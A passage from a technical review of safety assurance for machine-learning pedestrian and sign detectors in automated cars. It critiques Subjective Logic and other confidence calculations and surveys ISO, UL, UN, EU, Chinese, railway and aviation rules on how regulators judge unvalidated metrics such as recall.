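Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, likewise suggest combining assessors' confidence with failure-free testing or early deployment to get a worst-case estimate of long-term reliability. However, $\theta$ is difficult to justify. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* points out that earlier Bayesian work on self-driving cars left open where such prior knowledge should come from, and offers its own estimates of misclassification as a source. But nobody has shown how the pedestrian detector's misclassification of images relates to collisions. Raising $\theta$ from 80% to 90% because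 of good recall would cut 3.5 million km of driving without any evidence that doing so is safe.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective Logic, the calculus that Herd and Burton used for their traffic signs, keeps a lack of evidence separate from evidence of failure. An opinion about a claim has three parts, belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures,

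$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

The constant $W$ is normally 2. With no observations, $u$ is 1, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. Nine successes and one failure give $b=0.75$, $d=0.083$ and $u=0.167$. Ninety successes and ten failures give $b=0.882$, $d=0.098$ and $u=0.020$. The success rate is 90% in both cases, but the second has less uncertainty.

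Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is:

$$\text{Beta}\big(r+aW,\;s+(1-a)W\big)$$

The base rate $a$ is the probability to assume when there is no evidence, usually 0.5. With that value, the expected success rate is $(r+1)/(r+s+2)$, the same cautious adjustment that BMW's engineers made to their sensor counts. A 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the area under the curve.

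Opinions can also weaken one another. If assessor B has opinion $(b_B,d_B,u_B)$ about how trustworthy A's opinion is, trust discounting gives

$$b'=b_Bb_A,\qquad d'=b_Bd_A,\qquad u'=d_B+u_B+b_Bu_A$$

B scales A's belief and disbelief by B's trust in A and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. An assessor who is certain that a test report is worthless is therefore left completely uncertain about the claim, which is sensible because a worthless report isn't evidence for or against it.

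### From 98% to 94%

Herd and Burton's classifier recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 97.9%, which they rounded to 98%. To account for calibration, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the network's probability for the correct answer and 1. They reported a total squared error of 2.148 over the construction signs and used the resulting opinion to discount the recall. The table compares their figures with a recalculation from their formulas.

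| Step | Herd and Burton | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Recall opinion ($b$, $d$, $u$) | 0.975, 0.021, 0.004 | 0.975, 0.021, 0.004 |
| 95% interval for recall | 95.6% to 99.1% | 96.2% to 98.9% |
| Calibration opinion | 0.995, 0.004, 0.0002 | 0.991, 0.004, 0.004 |
| Discounted opinion | 0.971, 0.021, 0.01 | 0.967, 0.021, 0.013 |
| 95% interval after discounting | 94% to 99.4% | 94.3% to 99.2% |

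Two of the published steps look wrong. The first interval matches a 99% interval, not a 95% one. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) reports a lower bound of 96.4% for the very similar result of 500 signs found and 10 missed, which agrees with the recalculation. The calibration uncertainty should be $2/482$, or about 0.004. Dividing by all 12,629 test images instead of the 480 construction signs gives 0.0002.

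Understating the uncertainty narrows the final interval, but using a 99% interval widens it, so the lower bound happens to be about 94% with both errors or with neither. Correcting only the interval would raise it to about 95%.

Converting the final opinion back into counts shows the effect of the discount. An uncertainty of 0.0127 corresponds to about 155 signs, of which the classifier missed about three. A small error in the network's probabilities therefore reduces the evidence from a test on 480 signs to that of a test on 155.

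### Should calibration lower a counted recall?

There is little reason to discount recall in this way, because someone counted the 470 signs and that count does not depend on whether the network gave them probabilities of 0.6 or 0.99.

A classifier might recognise all 480 signs but give each a probability of only 0.6. Its squared error would be 0.16 per sign, or 76.8 in total. Herd and Burton's formulas would reduce the 480 successes to the equivalent of about ten, and the lower bound for recall would fall to roughly 71%.

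The score is also a poor measure of calibration here. Herd and Burton calculated it only on images that contain a construction sign, so a network that answered "construction sign" with complete certainty for every image would get a perfect score. The ten missed signs are also counted twice, because they worsen the score as well as lowering the recall. By the definition in the paper, each miss should add at least 0.25 to the total, since the network would have chosen "construction sign" if it had given that class a probability above 0.5. Ten misses should therefore add at least 2.5, but the reported total is 2.148, so Herd and Burton may have calculated the score in some other way.

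Calibration matters and needs its own requirement if the car uses the probabilities, for example to decide when to slow down or how to weigh the camera against a map. Doubts about the labels or the choice of images are better reasons than poor calibration to discount a recall figure, because they affect whether the count is right and whether it applies on the road.

Herd and Burton then reduce the lower bound to account for incomplete data coverage, using hypothetical values. It falls to 91% at 99% coverage of the listed conditions, and to 70% at 90% coverage. Lowering the bound is reasonable, but the size of the reduction comes from the formula, not from any observation of whether the missing conditions are harmless or include a hazard such as fog.

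### When the lower bound changes the decision

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) uses Subjective Logic to judge how confidently developers can say that a learned component meets a safety requirement. For example, if the requirement is a recall of at least 98%, the measured recall can be comfortably above 98% while its lower bound is below 98%.

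Sample size alone can change the lower bound. A classifier that misses one sign in 200 has a recall of 99.5% and a lower bound of about 97.3%. If it misses two in 400, the recall is the same but the lower bound is 98.2%. A developer whose classifier fails on the lower bound should find out whether the shortfall comes from too few images, which is easy to fix, or from a discount someone chose.

Herd, Zacchi and Burton extended the calculation from recall to the whole safety contract. For the claim that the camera and weather stay within the stated assumptions, they had only a judgement, "very likely true with high confidence", which they converted to $b=0.874$, $d=0.051$ and $u=0.075$. They used the 500 recognised and 10 missed signs as evidence for the claim that the classifier works when the assumptions hold. They had no information about whether the system would detect a violated assumption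 and switch itself off, so they assigned full uncertainty to that claim.

The result for the top claim was an expected value of 98%, with a lower bound of 89.6%. The expected value is hard to accept. It is as high as the 97.9% that applies when the assumptions hold, although they may not hold and nobody knows what happens then. Weighting the expected values in their own table by the probability of each case gives

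$$0.911\times0.979+0.089\times0.5\approx0.936$$

The published figure is higher, apparently because the software used a base rate of about 98% for the uncertain part of the top claim, while the other opinions use 50%. A base rate of 50% would give a lower bound of about 80%. A default setting that few reviewers would think to check therefore raises the lower bound by almost ten percentage points.

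### One estimate for each driving situation

CUBICS, discussed earlier for its results in rain and fog, uses Subjective Logic more convincingly because nearly all of its opinions come from counts. Herd and colleagues keep a separate opinion about the component for each driving situation and weight these using another opinion about how often each situation occurs. In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 trials and stayed less certain for the rarer situations.

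For the YOLOv12 object detector tested on driving images, the table also gives the uncertainty and a 95% interval calculated from the counts.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Uncertainty $u$ | Expected recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 65.3% | 64.7% to 65.9% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 65.0% | 63.6% to 66.4% |
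| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 58.1% | 53% to 63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 25.0% | 10% to 44% |

Combining the situations raised the uncertainty to 0.0017, which corresponds to a sample of about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The 95% interval widened from about ±0.6 to about ±2.8 percentage points. For bicycles, cars and lorries, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times the pooled value.

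The detector needs improvement in situations where its recall is low with little uncertainty, and more testing in those where its recall is acceptable but highly uncertain. Herd and colleagues put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, but it seems to belong in both, because even the top of its interval, 44%, is far below the recall in daylight. The interval treats the 22 people as independent observations, though, so the true uncertainty is larger if they appeared together in a few images.

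The base rate matters more when there is little data. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the expected recall in fog from 21.7% to 28.3%, but in clear daylight only from 64.99% to 65.03%. The detector missed the only lorry in the foggy night images, and CUBICS assigned an expected recall of 33%. This estimate is more sensible than concluding that the detector always misses lorries in fog, but nearly all of it comes from the default base rate of 50%.

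CUBICS also depends on knowing which situation the car is in. If the software gives an 80% probability to clear weather and 20% to fog when the detector misses someone, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a miss to clear weather and 0.2 to fog. This ignores that a miss is itself a sign of fog. If the detector misses 5% of people in clear weather and 50% in fog, the probability that this miss happened in fog is about 71%. The method therefore makes difficult situations look easier than they are.

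Herd and colleagues tested the effect of wrong weather labels by moving results from clear daylight into fog. They conclude that such errors mostly blur the differences between situations and do not produce overconfident results. However, their formulas suggest that wrong labels can make an estimate badly wrong while also making it look better supported. If 1% of the clear daytime results, about 42 people, were labeled as fog at dawn or dusk, expected recall for that condition would rise from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

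Herd and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of CUBICS. It counts every missed person equally, whether near or far, and it gives old observations the same weight as new ones, even if the detector's performance has since drifted.

### Implausible scores from plausible inputs

Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in an entire assurance argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five use Bayesian networks. For these, the analyst draws a node for each claim or source of doubt and supplies the probability of each node given the nodes that influence it, and software calculates the probability of the top claim. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or closely related methods, including Subjective Logic. The last takes weighted averages.

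In Dempster–Shafer theory, an analyst can assign belief to a set of answers without dividing it among them. For example, she might put 0.7 on "the detector is adequate", 0.1 on "it is inadequate" and 0.2 on "either". Her belief that the detector is adequate is then 0.7, and the plausibility of that claim, which also includes the undecided 0.2, is 0.9. Rules of combination merge the judgements of several sources into one.

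Graydon and Holloway slightly changed the worked examples from the original papers, keeping the same formulas and similar weights. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable.

One Dempster–Shafer technique scores how sufficient the evidence for a claim is. For a system with 21 hazards and good evidence for each, the top claim scored 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard almost entirely negative, and the score fell only to 0.765 because the good evidence for the other 20 outweighed it. When they relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.079. A decision about the same system would therefore depend on how someone had labelled its hazards.

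In an example with a Bayesian network, lowering confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Another technique scores a hazard log through questions such as whether someone independent checked it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent could earn a very high score, because a record of their incompetence counts as information on competence.

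The supporting evidence was limited. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. Their answers typically differed from the technique's results by 0.7 to 1.1 points, but the students also differed from their own earlier answers by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The experimenters used the same answers to set the technique's parameters and to test it. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had only seen a presentation about it.

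Graydon and Holloway object to using the scores to decide whether a system may enter service, though they do not reject the underlying mathematics. They propose research into whether different analysts get similar scores, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system produce similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Until somebody answers these questions, a confidence score is itself an unvalidated metric. Developers should ask the same questions about recall.

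### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby accept most of these counterexamples but argue that their own method avoids them. Their method requires reviewers to resolve the defeaters and judge every claim to be true before calculating anything. A hazard with almost entirely negative evidence would fail at that stage, so no average could hide it. In their view, Dempster–Shafer methods go wrong by checking the logic, weighing objections and measuring strength all at once.

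The formula also depends on how the claims support one another. If two independent lines of evidence address the same doubts, the doubts are multiplied. Confidence of 95% from testing and 90% from static analysis leaves a doubt of $0.05\times0.10$, which gives 99.5% confidence. Multiplying this by 90% confidence that the two lines really are independent gives 89.55%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. If the lines of evidence may overlap completely, the combined confidence is just the higher of the two figures, 95%.

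For claims about separate hazards, they average the confidence in each claim, weighted by risk. This largely answers the objection about numbering. Suppose confidence is 95% for one hazard and 50% for another, and each carries half the risk. The average is 72.5%, and it doesn't change if someone divides the first hazard into ten parts with 5% of the risk each. It rises to 90.9% only if the analyst wrongly gives all 11 hazards equal weight. They then multiply the average by the confidence that the list of hazards is complete, so doubt about completeness properly lowers the result. For example, 90% confidence in the individual hazards and 85% confidence in the list give 76.5% overall.

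The choice of formula greatly affects the calculated confidence. For example, if 20 claims each have 99% confidence and cover separate hazards, their weighted average is 99%. If the argument instead needs all 20 to be true and they may be correlated, Bloomfield and Rushby add up the doubts and get 80%. They used to recommend such cautious formulas for every argument but now reserve them for special cases, because the top claim always scored very low. This correction is reasonable, but it lets an analyst raise a score considerably by reclassifying a step.

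Their reply is least helpful for a learned component. The detector's main claim would probably remain unsupported, so the method would give it no score. No score is better than a misleading 86%, but developers still can't calculate confidence in the claim they are unsure about. Herd, Zacchi and Burton, who calculate such scores, agree with Graydon and Holloway that no formalism can guarantee the result by itself.

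Bloomfield and Rushby still see a use for numbers in decisions. They mention that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people read the phrase "fair chance" differently, with serious consequences. But they also mention that before the *Challenger* disaster, managers relied on precise risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

### Putting a number on an untested link

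One of their calculations shows which gaps matter most. Let $P$ be the confidence that the safety argument is right, $R_1$ the risk if it is right and $R_2$ the risk if it is wrong. The overall risk is

$$R=P\,R_1+(1-P)\,R_2$$

Suppose the pedestrian detector's developers expect one injury per 100 million km if their argument is right and 100 if it is wrong, and they are 90% confident that it is right. The overall risk is $0.9\times1+0.1\times100=10.9$ injuries per 100 million km, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Halving the risk under a correct argument would lower the total only to 10.45, while raising confidence to 95% would lower it to 5.95. The inputs are guesses, but raising confidence remains the more effective option over a wide range of them, so the developers should try to resolve doubts about the argument before they refine the detector.

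Subjective Logic can rank gaps in the same way. In Herd and Burton's example, the car has to hand control back to its driver before a construction site, and nobody has tested how closely recognising the sign corresponds to a successful handover. With no observations, the opinion about that link should be $b=0$, $d=0$, $u=1$. Discounting the classifier's recall by this opinion gives complete uncertainty, whether the classifier found 470 signs or 47,000.

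An expert could replace that empty opinion with "very likely true with high confidence", using the numbers from the later paper. The expected value for the handover then becomes 91.7%. Testing 100 times as many signs, with the same recall, would raise it only to 91.9%. The calculation correctly shows that the link is the weak point and that more sign images would be a waste of effort. But the 91.7% comes almost entirely from the expert's phrase and the default of 50%, and no combination rule can turn that phrase into evidence. To get evidence, the developers would have to drive towards construction sites and count the handovers.

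## What standards and regulators accept when no method is established

Standards bodies and regulators lack the same evidence that developers lack. Nobody can tell them what recall makes a pedestrian detector safe enough, but they have to write rules before carmakers sell the cars. They can prescribe techniques anyway, require each project to argue its own case, or bar learned components from safety functions. Most documents combine the first two, though one usually dominates. None of the standards and rules for cars, trains and aircraft discussed below bars all learned components from safety functions, but some discourage or exclude particular kinds of AI.

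### Prescribed techniques in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 mainly prescribes techniques. Engineers assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Its tables mark each technique as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each level. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends testing every condition in the code that can change a decision by itself. Engineers may use another technique if they explain why it meets the same requirement.

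The tables contain no recall threshold and no method for showing that recall correlates with collisions. They help with the software around the pedestrian detector, but not with the detector's unvalidated metrics.

### Acceptance criteria in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, relies more on argument. Developers choose and justify an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of collisions with pedestrians. They then set validation targets, such as a distance the car must drive without a dangerous miss, to show that it meets the criterion.

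The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The woman with the umbrella in low sun is an unknown hazardous scenario until someone sees the detector miss her. The developers can then retrain the network, add a radar or keep the car off the road at sunset, and check whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for unknown scenarios, for example by driving varied routes, until they can argue that the remaining ones are rare enough.

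Under ISO 21448, a recall of 95% is useful only if the developers connect it to the acceptance criterion. For the monitor for unfamiliar images to be useful, they also have to show how much it lowers the risk. The standard leaves the developers to set the criterion and, mostly, to judge what evidence is enough.

### A project-specific argument in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. According to its introduction, the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. It instead offers principles for a project-specific assurance argument.

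Developers still have obligations under ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example from the British standards body BSI, lists many of them. The following matter most for unvalidated evidence:

- Developers must justify the requirements they set for the AI system. If they require 95% recall, they have to explain how that makes the car safe enough.
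- They must argue that their design and development measures are effective. This applies to the monitor.
- They must tell the team responsible for the wider system if the AI system meets its requirements for only some inputs. If recall drops in night rain, that team might lower the car's speed or add a radar.

ISO/PAS 8800 has separate clauses on requirements, data, design, testing, safety analysis and operation. The work under each clause produces documents and results that can be used as evidence in the assurance argument. A further clause on assurance arguments covers categories of evidence and the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Developers need both targets and arguments, because a numerical target is of little use without a reason why it is high enough.

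ISO/TS 5083, one of two other documents that cover the whole automated driving system, gives guidance on design, testing and activities after release. According to BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, it applies to level 3 systems, which may ask a driver to take over, and level 4 systems, which need no driver within their ODD. It exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

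UL 4600, an American standard, relies most on argument. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes a claim-based safety case that covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the processes behind them. UL 4600 lists many topics for the safety case to address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no threshold for recall or collisions. It can prompt developers to explain how recall relates to collisions, but they have to find the evidence themselves.

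### Open thresholds in BSI's worked example

Hawkins uses the same stop-sign detector and limits as the AMLAS example described earlier and adds details about the data and tests. The example does not cover every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800, so it is not a complete safety case. The table lists the decisions that the example leaves to a real project.

| Step | What the example specifies | What remains open |
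|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety analysis | A permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles | The number |
| Safety requirement | Detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres | The calculation that leads to 95% |
| ML requirement | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | Why 0.90 satisfies all the safety requirements |
| Robustness requirement | The same precision in the listed rain, fog, glare and other conditions | How much fog counts as "low", "medium" or "high" |
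| Fog test | Precision of at least 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5 | How well a competent driver would see at that setting |

The first two rows need a calculation because a limit on missed frames does not determine how many signs the car misses entirely, as with Pai's airport signs. If the car passes 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and each is in view for the same number of frames, a detector could meet the 95% requirement and still miss 25 signs entirely. Whether that is acceptable depends on the number the example does not specify.

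Another requirement is ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the detector must report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames, which is how the AMLAS example is worded, or that it must never report a false sign with a confidence score above 99%. Under the second reading, a detector could comply while reporting a false sign in every frame with a score of 98%.

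The data requirements are concrete but hard to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes

$$4\times4\times4\times3\times3\times3=1{,}728$$

combinations, and the developers need images of every viable one. They have about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. If every combination were viable for every class, there would be 74,304 cases to cover, more than the number of images. Some combinations never occur, but the developers would still have very little data on many of the others. They find too few images of heavy rain, for example, and use generative AI to add more.

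The images come from Germany, but the car will drive in the UK. The developers in Hawkins's example remove signs that don't apply there and check that the two cameras perform comparably. Other differences remain, such as the side of the road most signs stand on, and a real project would have to test whether they matter.

The fog test is the clearest example of a precise result that doesn't answer the main question. The developers want the detector to be at least as good as a competent human driver at finding stop signs in fog. They add artificial haze to the images, and the chosen model keeps its required precision up to a haze setting of 0.5. To compare this with a driver, they would have to show people the same scenes or measure how far people can see in equivalent fog. Assessors can cite ISO/PAS 8800 to ask for that comparison, but the standard gives no figure to check it against.

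### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, both built around a safety case. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the rules are identical but fall under separate agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is part of a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. Under that agreement, a manufacturer can make a vehicle in one member country and sell it in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is part of a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China.

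Neither set of rules yet binds manufacturers directly. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had reported in June that it would enter into force about a month later. Each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of the global technical regulation, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator.

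#### What the safety case must contain

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, summarises the January draft of the global regulation. Under the draft, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, with regular internal and external audits, and write a safety case. In the safety case, the manufacturer must define safety objectives, identify hazards and explain how it has mitigated them. It must also show that testing was sufficient for the intended use and that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The manufacturer must describe the ODD, including roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

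The performance requirements are qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no particular technology. The developers of the pedestrian detector could therefore include a recall of 95% in their evidence, but the draft has no threshold to compare it with.

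The overall standard is that of a competent and careful human driver. A British proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have the manufacturer explain how it determines and applies that standard. The manufacturer could, for example, compare the car with a model of a reference driver or with a description of good driving behaviour. These methods could lead to different conclusions about the same car, so an assessor would need to examine the choice of method as well as the result.

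#### How authorities judge the evidence

Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Authorities assess whether each test environment is suitable, and Sidley says they may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. A June amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and its limits. For example, SMIRK's simulator gave every pedestrian the same radar signature. A manufacturer that used it would have to record this limitation, and an authority could reject its simulated results as evidence of how well the radar detects different people.

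The UN working group has also drafted guidance that explains the rules without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises several proposals for it from April and May. One from the European Commission suggests judging test coverage by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rule, and warns that none of these is enough on its own to document coverage. Another, on tests of the fallback response, removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and instead encourages manufacturers to explain the number and choice of scenarios. A third, however, encourages calculations to justify the number of test participants.

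Authorities can check a manufacturer's claims with confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. They can run these tests in simulation if the toolchain is suitable. Such tests could reveal that the car fails to brake for a person in a wheelchair, but a few successful runs would provide little evidence about rare failures.

The authority that grants the approval decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show a co-chair of the working group explaining that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle, the British representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting approval. If one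 authority judges the link between recall and collisions good enough, the car could therefore be allowed on the roads of many countries.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mainly intervenes afterwards through enforcement and defect investigations. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not turn the UN text into national regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

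#### What manufacturers report after release

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Vehicles must also store data about automated driving so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

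These reports can reveal some weaknesses in an unvalidated metric, but collisions and hard braking are easier to record than pedestrians the detector missed. If the detector loses track of a woman for five seconds and she steps back onto the pavement, there may be no event to report. Consumer Reports also wants manufacturers to state how far their cars have driven, because crash rates can't be calculated from crash counts alone.

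GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the European Commission has tested measures that might give earlier warning. In the SHRP2 dataset, which has 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. SHRP2 records human drivers, and the result does not show what crash rate to expect at a given distance. It is still useful evidence because the researchers compared the measures with actual crashes, which has not been done for recall.

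#### What the UN working group has left open

By October 2026, the working group was discussing gaps in the rules. The United Kingdom found requirements with no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Where an assessment provision is missing, a manufacturer knows what it must achieve but not how an authority will judge whether it has done so.

Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. A car with such a system may have no separate pedestrian detector, and investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Japan wants the group to identify the problems before deciding whether these systems need their own requirements.

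The Netherlands suggested an AI management system that would regulate how a manufacturer handles data, training, testing and changes, which it said would avoid product-specific AI tests and the re-approval of model updates. That would suit a company that retrains its detector every three months. But a good update process can still produce a detector that misses more people in night rain, so authorities would need another way to detect that decline.

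Another British paper considers approving the driving system separately from the vehicle. An independent audit could then serve several types of car, but the paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility might be unclear. In the earlier example of the dirty lens, for instance, the supplier might assume that the carmaker keeps the lens clean. The working group plans to submit final amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

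### Regional rules in Europe and China

The European Union already had a type-approval regulation for automated driving, Regulation 2022/1426. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) identifies three ways regulators responded to systems they could not fully inspect. They restricted the operational design domain (ODD), tested the whole system's behaviour in scenarios, and extended testing to public roads and to the period after sale.

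Testing the whole system is a sensible way to avoid relying on recall, because braking is the outcome that matters. But test scenarios can also be unrepresentative, and a car can pass them for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainties, and that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after release.

China has chosen a more detailed national rule, the mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which covers level 3 and level 4 systems. China's representative told the UN working party that the rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds further provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs gives its starting dates as 1 July 2027 for new types of vehicle and 1 July 2028 for all types.

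### Railways, aircraft and general functional safety

EN 50129, the European railway standard for electronic signalling systems, requires a safety case with evidence of quality management, safety management and technical safety. Developers also list safety-related application conditions, which are restrictions that the operator must observe. If the evidence for safe operation in fog is weak, the developers of a driverless train could make "no driverless operation in fog" one of these conditions. They would then have to show that the operator can recognise fog in time.

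The older software standards come closest to barring AI. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and EN 50128, the 2011 railway software standard, both mark AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" at higher integrity levels. Neither entry is about perception, and engineers can depart from the recommendation if they justify it, so the entries are a weak basis for either banning or accepting a pedestrian detector. Thomas and Conrad's advice to add redundancy and plausibility checks to driverless trains is a more useful guide.

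*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 technical report for all industries, tries to identify where existing methods are enough. It classifies AI by how critical its use is and by how well engineers can assure the technology. In Class I, engineers can apply existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards aren't enough on their own, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and methods for achieving them. In Class III, they don't know of suitable methods. ISO and IEC have worked on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

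The pedestrian detector would probably fall into Class II, because developers can test its recall, accuracy and robustness. But a known method, such as robustness training, may have no established benefit, so a developer who cites Class II in a safety case should still treat each method as unvalidated until there is evidence that it works.

Aviation combines a prescribed process with limits on use. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for "learning assurance", a documented process covering requirements, data, training and verification. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, and excludes models that continue learning in operation. EASA recognises that developers may be unable to fully explain a network and expects them to mitigate the remaining risk, for example with monitoring or a backup. In November 2025, it proposed more formal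 specifications and means of compliance. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have drafted a joint process standard for aviation ML, ARP6983/ED-324.

The process evidence that aviation emphasizes can establish that engineers specified, trained and tested a network carefully, but it doesn't validate their metrics. Pai still needed a separate calculation to connect missed images of airport signs to failed taxi operations.

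### The dispute over fixed tests

People who prefer fixed tests want to know in advance what a manufacturer has to achieve. Consumer Reports argues that a comparison with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria, because a manufacturer couldn't certify compliance with confidence and NHTSA couldn't readily check it if a problem arose. In a 2024 survey by the organisation, 59% of US adults strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that automated cars detect people, vehicles and objects as well as human drivers do.

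Fixed tests also make it harder for companies to choose the evidence that suits them. NCC Group's *Goal-based regulation* warns that broad goals such as "safer than a human driver" encourage companies to select favourable data unless regulators require a structured argument and evidence. It cites the distance driven between human interventions as an example. This measure depends partly on how cautiously a company tests and which interventions it counts as critical, so two companies with equally safe cars could report very different figures.

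A test can exclude a clearly unsafe car at modest cost. Suppose a regulator stages 300 independent encounters with pedestrians and rejects any car that fails to brake in time. A car that fails in 1% of such encounters would pass only about 5% of the time:

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.049$$

But a car that fails once in 1,000 encounters would pass about 74% of the time, and could be too dangerous for city streets. A larger test would catch more such cars, but no regulator could stage the millions of encounters needed to rule out much rarer failures. Publishing the exact scenarios would also let developers tune their cars to pass. The regulator could reduce that problem by drawing scenarios at random from a much larger published set.

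A fixed limit on an unvalidated metric would be less useful than such a driving test. If the law required 95% recall, detector A with its isolated misses and detector B with its five-second lapse would both pass. Developers would also have a reason to raise the legal score even if that made the detector worse in night rain. Regulators should test whether the car avoids pedestrians, and should not set a recall limit until someone has shown how recall relates to safety.

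The main advantage of a safety case is that developers can adapt it to the system and its surroundings. ISO makes this argument for ISO/PAS 8800, and Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes the UN rules as a similar move away from prescription. A safety case can also cover matters that developers cannot test on a track. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the gaps* argues that technical measures alone cannot make risk tolerable in such complex systems, because safety also depends on people, operating procedures and regulation.

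This flexibility is dangerous if nobody outside the company examines the argument. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" if the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It wants independent assessment, enforceable standards and continued compliance with existing vehicle rules. That combination seems better than either fixed tests or arguments alone. Regulators could use driving tests to reject cars with obvious weaknesses, then require an argument about failures too rare for those tests to detect.

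They could also be stricter about arguments without waiting for a new method. An authority could require a derivation for every numerical threshold, an estimate of the benefit of every claimed mitigation, and evidence that every simulation result carries over to the road. Where the developers lack this support, the authority could record the claim as unsupported and limit the approval to conditions where the rest of the evidence is sufficient. For the pedestrian detector, that might mean lower speeds, a radar that can trigger braking without the camera, or no driving in night rain. If the developers still need the claim that recall tracks collisions to justify releasing the car, the authority has good reason to refuse approval.

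## Putting a system into service with known gaps

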